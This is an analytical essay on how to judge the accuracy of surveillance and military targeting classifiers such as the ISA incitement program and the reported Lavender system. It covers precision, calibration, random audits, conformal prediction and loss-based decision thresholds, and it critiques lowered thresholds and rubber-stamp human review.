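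Ramati's selection of cases may also explain part of the result. He had removed cases with earlier testimony, so the remaining cases would have few witnesses. A flagged man caught with a weapon might have faced a more serious charge, and his indictment would not have resembled the ones Ramati attributed to the program. The files are therefore good evidence that the courts punished many people without any sign of a plan, but the program's precision can't be calculated from them.

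Only five of the 104 got bail. The others accepted plea bargains, with sentences of nine to twelve months, or spent four to twelve months in administrative detention. The appeals court had doubts about the ISA's reasoning, and the judge asked whether arresting young people for their posts was like searching for a coin under a lamp because the light was better there. After the court released some defendants, prosecutors began asking it to delay releases so that the army could consider administrative detention.

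### Did the program prevent attacks?

Israeli officials have claimed great success. Yossi Sariel, in the book that describes his "target machine", wrote that the program helped to prevent tens of attacks a month. Nadav Argaman, who headed the ISA, put the total at 1,100, and Erik Barbing, who ran its cyber unit, spoke of hundreds over three years. DB explained that the total is in the thousands if every warning call counts as a prevented attack, but far lower if only arrests count. These are all counts of interventions, and nobody knows how many of the people would have attacked.

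The monthly number of attacks did fall after the program started, but it had been falling already. These are the ISA's figures for attacks of all kinds, as Ramati charts them:

| Period | Attacks per month |
|---|---|
| March to August 2015 | 126 on average |
| September 2015 | 218 |
| October 2015 | 601 |
| November 2015 | 317 |
| December 2015 | 237 |
| January 2016, when the program started | 165 |
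| February 2016 to March 2017 | 107 on average |

Attacks had fallen by 60% between October and December, before the program was running. The army was also arresting inciters, working more closely with the Palestinian Authority and withholding work permits from attackers' families. Some commanders credit these measures with ending the wave.

Ramati compared the periods before and after the program started with a standard statistical test and got a p-value of 0.16, meaning that if the two periods differed only by chance, a difference at least this large would turn up 16% of the time. This does not give the probability that the program and the drop were connected, just as a false positive rate does not give the share of flags that are wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to read the result as an 84% chance of a connection, as Ramati suggests a counterterrorism agency might.

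Suppose one security measure in ten works, and half of those that work produce a difference this large. Out of 100 measures, 5 that work and about 14 that don't would show such a difference. Any given one of these 19 would then have about a 26% chance of being a measure that works. With other assumptions, that chance could be much higher or lower, because the p-value alone does not determine it.

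The result also depends on which figures go into the test. The same test applied to the monthly totals above gives a p-value of about 0.02, so Ramati presumably used a different series. That is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it wouldn't show that the program caused the drop. The earlier period contains the peak of the wave, so almost anything introduced in January 2016 would have appeared to work.

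It would be more useful to know how many of the people who carried out attacks after January 2016 were already on the program's lists. The ISA could calculate this from its own records. The figure would give a rough idea of the program's recall, although it would omit anyone the ISA stopped before they could attack.

Ramati concludes that the ISA would have done about as well by picking 2,000 politically active young men at random and giving them the same warnings and arrests. That is possible, but nobody has made the comparison. BC admitted not knowing how many of the flagged people would have attacked, but said the program supplied names the agents could not have found otherwise. DB thought the calls and arrests reduced violence by making people more careful about what they posted. If so, the program could have reduced attacks even if none of the people it flagged would have attacked, and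 a drop in attacks would not be evidence that its scores were accurate.

### The colonel's talk

The second system looks for members of armed groups, whereas the ISA was looking for people who might act alone. The best official description of such a system comes from the February 2023 talk by "Colonel Yoav", the head of the AI center at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch believes the talk was about Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

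The colonel described the method as "positive unlabeled learning". Unit 8200 starts with a known group, works out its members' close circles and relevant features, ranks other people by these, and sets a threshold. He said that people "of flesh and blood" make the final decisions.

He also said that the unit had used the tool during its operation in Gaza in May 2021. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports that the unit's AI tools helped produce 200 new targets and that the unit updated the system about 150 times during the operation. The operation lasted eleven days, which means about 14 updates a day, so an accuracy check from the first day might not have applied to the version in use on the last.

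Press reports of the talk differ on whom the tool was searching. Israel Defense describes a system that finds dangerous people from a list of "previously incriminated people", which suggests a search for new suspects. According to Ynetnews, the tool picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". Finding leaders among known militants is much easier. If one known militant in 50 is a rocket commander, the prevalence is 2%, and the people wrongly flagged are still militants, whereas in a search of the general population they are civilians. Slides from the talk support the broader reading because they show the system rating other Palestinians by their similarity to militants.

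### What officers said about Lavender

In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets in the war that began in October 2023. They said that the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four said that it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. The officers did not say how many of these people the army attacked.

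About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. The 10% error is therefore the share of flags that were wrong, so the check measured precision, at 90%, but not recall.

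A precision of 90% is possible, but there are several reasons to doubt that it applied to all 37,000 people on the list. If it did, Lavender correctly marked 33,300 members and wrongly marked 3,700 others. Members would then make up at least 1.4% of Gaza's 2.3 million people, fourteen times the prevalence in the invented territory, and the false positive rate would be about 0.16%.

The first source of uncertainty is the sample size. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could reasonably be anywhere from 7% to 14%, or between about 2,600 and 5,100 mistakes among the 37,000.

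The definition of a correct answer matters more. Abraham describes the sample as a check of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the 10% as people who did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians, so the two definitions could give very different results. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people marked are fighters, 100 are civilian employees of Hamas and 100 have no connection to it. The precision is 90% if the checkers count anyone affiliated with Hamas and 80% if they count only fighters.

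Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil-defence workers. He warned that this would make the system more likely to select civilians with similar communication patterns. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition as those who trained the system, they would have counted flagged civil-defence workers as correct identifications.

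The human reviewers may have relied on the same intelligence as the model. If a database wrongly linked a phone to a militant, an analyst who looked up the phone's owner in that database would have repeated the mistake.

The officers said Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police officers, civil-defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to militants. They said it also marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A senior officer, B., said most of the mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man".

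### The army's denial

The army (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it has no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one. It described the "system" as only a database that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on militants up to date, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target.

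The three accounts compare as follows:

| Question | Colonel's talk, 2023 | Officers' testimony, 2024 | Army's statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does software rate people as possible militants? | Yes, by their similarity to known ones | Yes, from 1 to 100 | No, a database cross-references intelligence |
| How does the army choose the threshold? | Unit 8200 sets it after ranking people | It lowered the threshold when it needed targets | No threshold mentioned |
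| What do people do? | They make the final decisions | They mostly checked that a junior target was male | They examine each target independently |

The statement is hard to reconcile with the colonel's talk, which was public and came from the army itself. It denies trying to predict whether a person is a terrorist, which is a fair description of what the colonel said his tool did. The army could argue that the database and the colonel's tool are different things, or that a tool that suggests names does not "identify" anyone, though the statement denies prediction as well. NZ Herald separately describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that uses a percentage score.

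The talk does not show what officers did with the scores eight months later. The evidence for that is testimony on one side and a description of the rules on the other, and both could be accurate if officers did not follow the rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems.

The officers' accounts are also hard to reconcile. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than two weeks, at the start of the war. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking system a few weeks later. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently, but the disagreement makes it harder to tell how many strikes relied on the lists.

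Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel have since broken military secrecy to describe the use of automated software in Gaza and the number of civilian deaths approved in advance. A documentary, *NAZA*, is about to be released, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. Ben Daniel argued in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible. That argument depends heavily on how much thought went into each decision, which witnesses can describe. Establishing the error rate would require the records of the sample or a new investigation of the people marked.

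### A threshold that moved with demand

B. told Abraham that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Commanders shouted for more targets, he said, and at its peak the system produced 37,000. Another officer said that when the pace of attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative.

Lowering a threshold adds people whose scores were previously too low. If the scores carry any information, these people are less likely to be members than those already on the list. In this invented example, an army lowers its threshold twice:

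| | Members among them | Innocent people among them | Precision for these names | Precision for the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 names | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Next 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% | 80% |
| Next 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 67% |

An officer who remembers that a check of the first 10,000 names found 90% precision may still rely on that figure when he receives a name from the last 10,000, most of whom are innocent. A new check of the whole list would also mislead him, because it would find 67% precision, while precision among the last 10,000 is only 40%. To measure the new names' accuracy, the army would have to sample them separately each time it lowered the threshold. If the 90% figure for Lavender came from a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, then more than 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked.

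B. said that defining a Hamas operative more broadly was a second way to get more names. The machine then began to flag civil-defence workers and police officers, who in his view did not really endanger soldiers. A broader definition can be harder to notice than a lower threshold, because if the checkers adopt it too, the measured precision may stay at 90% while the share of fighters on the list falls.

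In both cases people chose the error rate, whether or not they meant to. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch as saying that the army's use of such systems comes down to "human decisions". A threshold based on the harm done by each kind of mistake would change only if that harm or the quality of the scores changed, but one based on the number of bombs available or the number of targets a commander wants can change every day. The people affected by the additional errors have no influence on it.

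### What a reviewer has to add

According to B., the only remaining check on a junior target was confirming that he was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

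A reviewer makes a list more accurate only if he rejects innocent people at a higher rate than members. In terms of odds,

odds after review = odds before × (share of members approved / share of innocent people approved)

Suppose that a system flags 900 members and 100 innocent people. Ten of the innocent people are women and 60 are men who work in civil defence. Twenty of the members, all men, work in civil defence too. The result depends on what the reviewer does:

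| Reviewer's rule | Members approved | Innocent people approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Reject one in ten at random | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Reject women | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| Reject women and civil-defence workers | 880 | 30 | 97% |

The second reviewer's 100 rejections do not change the precision, though they may make him seem careful. The last reviewer rejects 90 people and removes most of the errors, because he knows something about them that the score does not take into account, such as where a man works or who is using his phone this week. With that information, he doesn't need to assess the phone records more accurately than the machine does.

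The male voice check supplied some new information. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, an officer who listened to a call would hear a woman and could reject the target. But B. said most mistakes involved phones that had passed to a son, a brother or another man, whose voice would seem to confirm the target.

The ISA's agents had more time, and they discarded many alerts. But the evidence in the 104 incitement cases consisted of the defendants' Facebook posts and their statements after arrest. The posts were also among the program's main data sources, so a prosecutor or judge who read them was mostly looking at the same evidence again. The interrogations could have produced new evidence, but Ramati found no sign of any in the indictments.

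Even a reviewer with good information may defer to the machine because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Human Rights Watch summarizes research, including some on military tools, which found that people scrutinize such output less and may go on relying on it when other information contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias is less likely to look for evidence of a mistake, and less likely to act on it if he finds it. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross has also identified overreliance as a risk when people must produce many targets quickly.

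An army could measure the effect on its own reviewers by secretly mixing in names it already knows to be wrong and ensuring that no strike followed. If the reviewers approved 99% of the real members but also 95% of the planted mistakes, their review would raise precision from 90% to only 90.4%. The army says that analysts examine every target independently, and this kind of test would show how well that procedure works.

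Some officers thought more human judgment would have made matters worse. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly." An angry reviewer may indeed approve everyone or judge people inconsistently. But people had chosen the training data, and commanders under the same pressure were asking for lower thresholds, which the machine would apply even if they were set out of vengeance.

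Another officer explained that "mistakes were treated statistically." He said officers knew the system was statistically fine even when they weren't sure about a particular person. In the example above, the list is 90% right on average, but only 20 of the 80 civil-defence workers on it are members. An officer who knows a man's occupation and still relies on the average is ignoring relevant evidence.

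### Strikes that nobody checked

The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to bomb junior targets at home because they were easier to find there. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked man entered his family's house. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed a strike on a junior target to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The army says it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each target individually and does not carry out strikes when that harm would be excessive.

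The list's precision measures only how many of the people named on it are members, and doesn't count anyone killed alongside them. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose the army used a list with 90% precision to bomb 100 houses, each with one listed person and ten civilians, and everyone inside died. It would kill 90 members, 10 people wrongly marked as members and 1,000 others, so about 8% of the dead would be members.

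That calculation assumes that the marked man was at home. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family's house when the target was somewhere else. In one case, an officer recalled, the army believed a man was at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after such a strike whether it had killed the target and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said that the army stopped doing this for junior targets marked by AI to save time. They often did not know whether the target was dead, and they did not know how many other people had been killed. Without those checks, the army had no routine way of learning if it had bombed the house of a man who had merely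 been given a militant's old phone.

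## What a calibrated probability can say about one person

Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A score of 90 may mean only that someone ranks above 90% of the population, not that he has a 90% chance of being a militant. In the invented territory, people in that top tenth would have, on average, at most a 1% chance of being members.

### What calibration requires

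Suppose a program gives people with features x the probability f(x). The program is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

Pr(y=1 | f(x)=p) = p

If a program is calibrated, 30% of the people who get a probability of 30% are members, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. The usual measure of how far a program falls short of this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It is the average gap between each probability the program gives and the true share of members among the people who received it, weighted by the share of the population in each group.

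Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a program that gives everyone the population average is calibrated. In the territory, 1,000 of the million adults are members, so such a program would give every adult a probability of 0.1%. Its ECE would be zero, but the service would have no reason to look at one person rather than another.

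In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) compares two perfectly calibrated weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always gives a 50% chance of rain. The other has a crystal ball, gives either 0% or 100%, and is always right.

A low ECE also means little when the group is rare. Suppose a program gives people who often change phones a 9% chance of membership and everyone else 0.01%, but the true figures are 2% and 0.08%. The probability for a phone-changer is 4.5 times too high, yet the ECE is only 0.14 percentage points, because few people change phones often and the error for everyone else is tiny. A program that gave everyone a 0% chance would have a lower ECE, 0.1 percentage points.

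### Turning scores into probabilities

Two standard methods convert scores into probabilities. *Platt scaling* puts the program's raw output z through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(az+b)), and chooses a and b to fit people whose status is known. *Isotonic regression* sorts people whose status is known by score and merges neighbors into bands until the share of members never falls as the score rises. Each band's share becomes the probability for everyone in it.

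Both methods need a sample of people whose status is known, including innocent people. The reviewers produced one by reading 97 veterans' charts for signs of self-harm, but a service with only a list and a pool has none. If the service used "on the list" as the label instead, either method would give a calibrated chance of being listed. Someone who changes phones would get 1.8%, whether their true chance of membership was 9% or 2%.

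Recent methods try to check calibration from PU data alone. Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama (2026), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, report that their estimate of the ECE performs about as well as one that uses full labels. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, extend the idea to subgroups and use it to correct the probabilities. For any set of people with similar scores, the check compares two numbers:

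1. the estimated number of members in the set, which is the size of the whole group multiplied by the share of known cases who fall in the set
2. the number of members the program predicts there, which is the sum of the probabilities it gives

In the territory, 90% of the known cases are phone-changers, so the first number is 900. A program that gives each of the 10,000 phone-changers a 9% chance of being a member also predicts 900, so it passes. But the first number is right only if the known cases are a random sample of members. If the service catches phone-changers far more often than other members, the program still passes, even though only 200 phone-changers are members.

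The check also requires the prevalence. If the service believed that the group had 2,000 members, the first number would be 1,800, and a correct program would appear to give phone-changers half the probability it should. Futami and Ishida prove that a mistake in the prevalence can shift the estimated calibration error by as much as the mistake itself. In the territory, a mistake of only 0.1 percentage points would be as large as the whole group.

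Futami and Ishida tested the method on four public datasets with six types of classifier, and its estimates were mostly close to those based on the true labels. Classifiers trained on PU data were initially less well calibrated than those trained on full labels, but corrections that used only PU data often improved their calibration. In further tests on images and online comments, the corrections caused no large loss of accuracy. A version of Platt scaling adapted to PU data also did well. These results are encouraging for someone who knows the prevalence and has a fair list, though Futami and Ishida name the need for a reliable prevalence figure as a main limitation.

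*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of calibration for biased lists. It adjusts the cut-off for classifying someone as a member, which is useful for sorting people but doesn't turn their scores into probabilities.

In some fields, theory can replace labels. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) deals with scientists who test thousands of hypotheses without knowing which are true. They do know that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no real effect, and this is enough to calibrate the scores. A security service has no comparable theory of how innocent people use their phones.

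### Reporting a range

If the data can't settle on one probability, the service could report all the probabilities that fit. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. It takes three steps:

1. Choose plausible ranges for the prevalence, the purity of the list and the labeling propensities.
2. Discard any combination that contradicts the data.
3. Calculate a person's probability under each remaining combination, and report the lowest and the highest.

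For a list whose mistakes are random, Jain and colleagues prove that a combination of prevalence α and purity β remains possible after the second step exactly when α/β is at most α⁺ and (1 − β)/(1 − α) is at most β⁺. The service can calculate both limits, α⁺ and β⁺, from its data. In the territory, these conditions allow at most about 20 random mistakes on the list.

The table gives the range for a phone-changer who is not on the list, assuming that every name on the list is correct:

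| What the service assumes | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members, all equally likely to be caught | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 members; it catches 20% to 90% of those who change phones | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 members, caught in any pattern | 0% | 8.1% |
| 500 to 5,000 members, all equally likely to be caught | 2.7% | 44% |
| 500 to 5,000 members, caught in any pattern | 0% | 49% |
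| Any number of members, caught in any pattern | 0% | 100% |

The size of the group mainly limits the top of the range. If there are only 800 hidden members, they can make up at most 8.1% of the 9,820 unlisted phone-changers, however the service finds people. The bottom of the range depends mostly on how evenly the service catches members, since it may already have found every member who changes phones.

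Allowing for up to 40 wrong names of any kind barely changes these figures. With 1,000 members, the top of the range rises from 8.1% to 8.6%. The effect is much larger if all 40 names belong to one small group. For the civil-defence workers, the data then fit both 0% and 100%.

A service that reports the midpoint of a range as its best estimate has added an assumption without stating it, because a range of 0% to 49% doesn't make 25% more likely than 2%.

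Methods that produce a single answer also have to add an assumption. Bekker and colleagues observe that the usual assumptions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to overlooked members. In the territory, a method of this kind that treated the list as correct would give every phone-changer a 100% chance of membership. For anyone who resembles the known cases, the conventional answer is therefore close to the least favorable one the data allow.

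### Random audits

A random audit measures the accuracy of the flags directly, so it doesn't require knowing the prevalence, the purity of the list or the propensities. The service picks flagged people at random, and investigators determine whether each one is a member, using evidence that the program did not use. The investigators should not know the scores.

If a share q of all the flags are wrong, the chance that n random checks find no mistake is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5% and 59 checks, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if 59 checks find no mistakes, the service can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its flags are wrong. To claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, it needs 299 checks without a mistake. Finding even one mistake raises the numbers considerably:

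| Mistakes found | Checks needed to support "under 5% wrong" | Checks needed to support "under 1% wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The service has to decide how many people to check before the audit starts. If it keeps adding people until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence is too high. The "95%" describes the audit procedure, and means that if 5% or more of the flags were wrong, an audit of 59 people would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors.

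The number of checks required hardly depends on how many people the system flags. Fifty-nine are enough for a list of 1,000 names or 37,000, so cost is a poor reason to skip them. Establishing the truth about each person is the hard part, and an audit can go wrong there in several ways.

An audit, like the reported check of Lavender's list, may miss mistakes if the investigators rely on the program's own sources or use the same loose definition of membership as the people who drew up the list. Its result may also stop applying when people's behavior changes or the service lowers the threshold.

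Suppose investigators confirm that 50 of the 59 people are members but can't find out about the other nine. If the service drops those nine, the audit shows no errors, but if all nine are innocent, the list is wrong about 15% of the sample. People who are hard to confirm as members are probably innocent more often than the rest, so leaving them out makes the list look more accurate than it is.

Investigators also make mistakes, but the service can correct for these if it knows how often they happen. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses the formula

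true share = (share judged to be members − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of innocent people whom investigators wrongly judge to be members, and b is the share of members whom they correctly identify. If a is 20% and b is 90%, and the investigators judge 76% of the flagged people to be members, the true share is 80%. The correction fails if seeing a high score makes investigators more willing to judge someone a member.

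Even a perfect audit gives an average for the whole list. Suppose one flagged person in a hundred is a firefighter, all the firefighters are innocent, and everyone else on the list is a member. An audit of 59 people has a 55% chance of including no firefighters. The claim that fewer than 5% of the flags are wrong would be true, even though every flag on a firefighter would be wrong.

### Which group does a person belong to?

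Suppose that 900 of the 10,000 phone-changers are members. A thousand of the phone-changers drive taxis, and only 10 of those drivers are members. Fifty of the drivers have a relative on the known list, and 5 of those 50 are members. A driver who changes phones and has a listed relative then has three probabilities of membership:

| What the program uses | Probability |
|---|---|
| He often changes phones | 9% |
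| He often changes phones and drives a taxi | 1% |
| He often changes phones, drives a taxi and has a relative on the list | 10% |

All three are correct for the groups they describe. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*, and it also arises in medicine. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) notes that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks, and shows that there is no unique way to divide a population's risk among its members.

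Dawid says that a forecaster who has more detailed information should use it, but using the most detailed group available does not solve the problem. Each new detail makes the group smaller, and with enough details the driver is the only person left in it. The share of members in that group is then either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the driver is a member, which is what the service was trying to find out.

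Dawid therefore tries to start from individual probabilities and test them against what happens. He compares a forecaster's average probability with how often the event happened, both overall and in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. For example, if it rains on alternate days, a forecaster who always says 50% matches the overall frequency but fails on the odd-numbered days. Dawid shows that any two forecasters who use the same information and pass all these tests must give nearly the same probabilities in the long run.

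This result is the strongest argument for an objective individual probability, but it has two gaps. It concerns long sequences, so a forecaster could change the number for one person, or for any finite number of people, and still pass the tests. A forecaster with different information could also pass them with different numbers. Dawid concludes that there is no objective individual risk for a forecast to match.

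He would still make such forecasts. For a prisoner seeking parole, he would give the odds at which he would bet on the man committing a violent act, and he thinks others could reasonably trust those odds if his earlier forecasts had agreed with the outcomes. Unlike a parole board, a service that never learns whether the people it flagged were members can't build up such a record of forecasts and outcomes.

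### When equally good models disagree

The probability also depends on choices made by whoever builds the model. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much these choices matter when doctors estimate the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They devised 594 reasonable ways to build a model, varying the type of model, the definitions of some measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. They trained each version on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

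When a single method was repeated on new training samples of 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned only 4 percentage points on average. Across all 59,400 models, that range averaged 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. The models still distinguished malignant from benign tumors well. More data reduced the disagreement due to sampling but hardly reduced the rest.

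About 37% of the tumors were malignant, and Barreñada and colleagues note that the spread would be smaller for a rarer condition. They also think a model can be worth using even if its estimates for individuals are unreliable, because it may improve decisions on average. That is reasonable when a doctor can discuss the estimate with the patient and order another test.

Even models built in the same way can disagree. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained neural networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their set. Yet the share of cases on which copies disagreed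 ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

A patient in the second group might get a different diagnosis because of a random number. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the term "crisis of justifiability" for this problem. If one model would refuse someone a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the lender has trouble explaining why the first model's answer should count.

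Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running many models and passing a case to a human expert when the models disagree. This is sensible, but in their tests all the models sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Agreement would be particularly weak evidence in PU learning, because every model learns from the same list. If that list includes 40 innocent firefighters, 50 models may all rate firefighters as suspicious.

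Another approach is to find the people about whom two models disagree and adjust the predictions for them. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested such a procedure and found that the two models were usually identical afterwards. But someone needs the true answers for people in the disputed group to know which model to correct. Without those answers, the models could end up agreeing on either prediction.

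### Calibration for many groups at once

*Multicalibration* requires a program to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. A group can be any set of people that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded features, such as "taxi drivers under 30 who live in the north". Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent a program from treating a whole community as average and overlooking the people in it who differ.

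The algorithm starts with any set of predictions. It searches for a group in which people with about the same predicted probability are members more or less often than predicted, shifts their probabilities toward the true share, and repeats until it finds no large discrepancy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this process ends and that it reduces overall accuracy very little, if at all. When it changes the predictions a lot, it makes them more accurate.

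This is much better protection than ordinary calibration. A program that gave everyone 0.1% would fail as soon as someone compared phone-changers with other people. But multicalibration has three demanding requirements:

- The algorithm needs people whose true status is known.
- Each group must be large enough to measure. If the service checks only groups that make up at least 1% of the territory, it will never check 400 civil-defence workers.
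- The recorded features must identify the group. Nothing can protect firefighters as a group if the data don't include occupation or something closely related to it.

The first requirement can be enormous. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that, in the hardest cases, the number of labeled people needed for multicalibration grows roughly with 1/ε³, where ε is the acceptable calibration error. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε². If the acceptable error is 0.1 percentage points, equal to the prevalence in the territory, multicalibration needs on the order of a billion people and ordinary calibration a million, ignoring constants.

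Futami and Ishida's version replaces the labeled people with PU data, so mistakes on the list carry over into the check. If a fifth of the list are civil-defence workers and the program estimates that the group has 1,250 members, the check puts the number of civil-defence workers in the group at 250. The program gives each of the 400 civil-defence workers a probability of 62.5%, which also adds up to 250. The program would therefore pass the check for civil-defence workers, although all 400 are innocent.

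### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. For each person, the answer could be "member", "innocent" or both. The method works as follows:

1. Take people whose status is known and whom the program did not train on. Measure how badly the true answer for each person fits the program's output.
2. Find the level of misfit that 95% of these people don't exceed.
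3. For a new person, report every answer whose misfit is no greater than that level.

If the new people come from the same population as the old ones, the set will contain the true answer at least 95% of the time on average, however bad the program is. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) explains that the standard method needs a separate group of people whose true outcomes are known, which PU data don't include.

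Average coverage can also be high when a method is wrong about every member. In the territory, a method that answered "innocent" for everyone would easily meet the 95% target. Requiring 95% coverage separately for members and for innocent people would fix that, but it would still allow the answer "member" alone for 5% of innocent people, or about 50,000 adults.

A related method for detecting unusual cases suits PU data better. It compares a person's score with those of a reference group of innocent people and flags the person if, for example, fewer than 0.1% of the group score as high. Since nearly everyone in the unlabeled pool is innocent, the pool can stand in for the reference group despite the few hidden members in it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that such contamination usually makes the method too cautious, so it misses real targets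 rather than flagging more innocent people.

This method limits the false positive rate. The service would still need the prevalence of members to calculate how likely a flagged person is to be one.

Conformal selection methods try to limit the share of flagged people who are innocent, but they also need true outcomes. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) uses PU learning to train its scores, but selects its positive examples from calibration data with known outcomes. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) develops a method for cases where some recorded outcomes are wrong, which existing methods handle poorly.

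These methods usually guarantee a limit on the *false discovery rate*. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that this rate is an average over the randomness in the data, and instead looks for limits on the share of mistakes in the list a user has chosen. For example, a method with a false discovery rate of 10% could produce nine lists with no mistakes and a tenth list on which everyone is innocent.

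## When a probability is enough to act against someone

Suppose a service knows the probability *p* that a man is a member and must decide whether to act against him. It can go wrong in two ways. Acting against an innocent man does an amount of harm L_FP, the loss from a false positive. Leaving a member alone does an amount L_FN, the loss from a false negative. The expected harm is (1 − p)·L_FP if the service acts and p·L_FN if it doesn't, so acting does less harm when

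p > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN)

The harms in this table are invented, and only their ratio matters:

| Act | Harm if he is innocent | Harm of leaving a member alone | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning phone call | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Search of his home | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Months of detention | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Killing | 99 | 1 | 99% |

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that ratio, punishment requires a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or about 91%. In the invented territory, the classifier flags 90% of members and 1% of innocent people. A flagged person has an 8% chance of being a member, which is enough to justify a phone call but not a search.

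L_FN should include only the harm that the act would prevent and a milder act would not. If watching a member's house would prevent nine-tenths of the harm that killing him would, only the remaining tenth counts in favor of killing him. The ratio in the bottom row then becomes 990 to 1, and the threshold rises to 99.9%.

The formula also leaves out harm to bystanders, which does not depend on whether the target is a member. If the expected harm to them is B, the threshold becomes (L_FP + B)/(L_FP + L_FN). When B exceeds L_FN, the threshold is above 100%, so no probability is high enough to justify acting.

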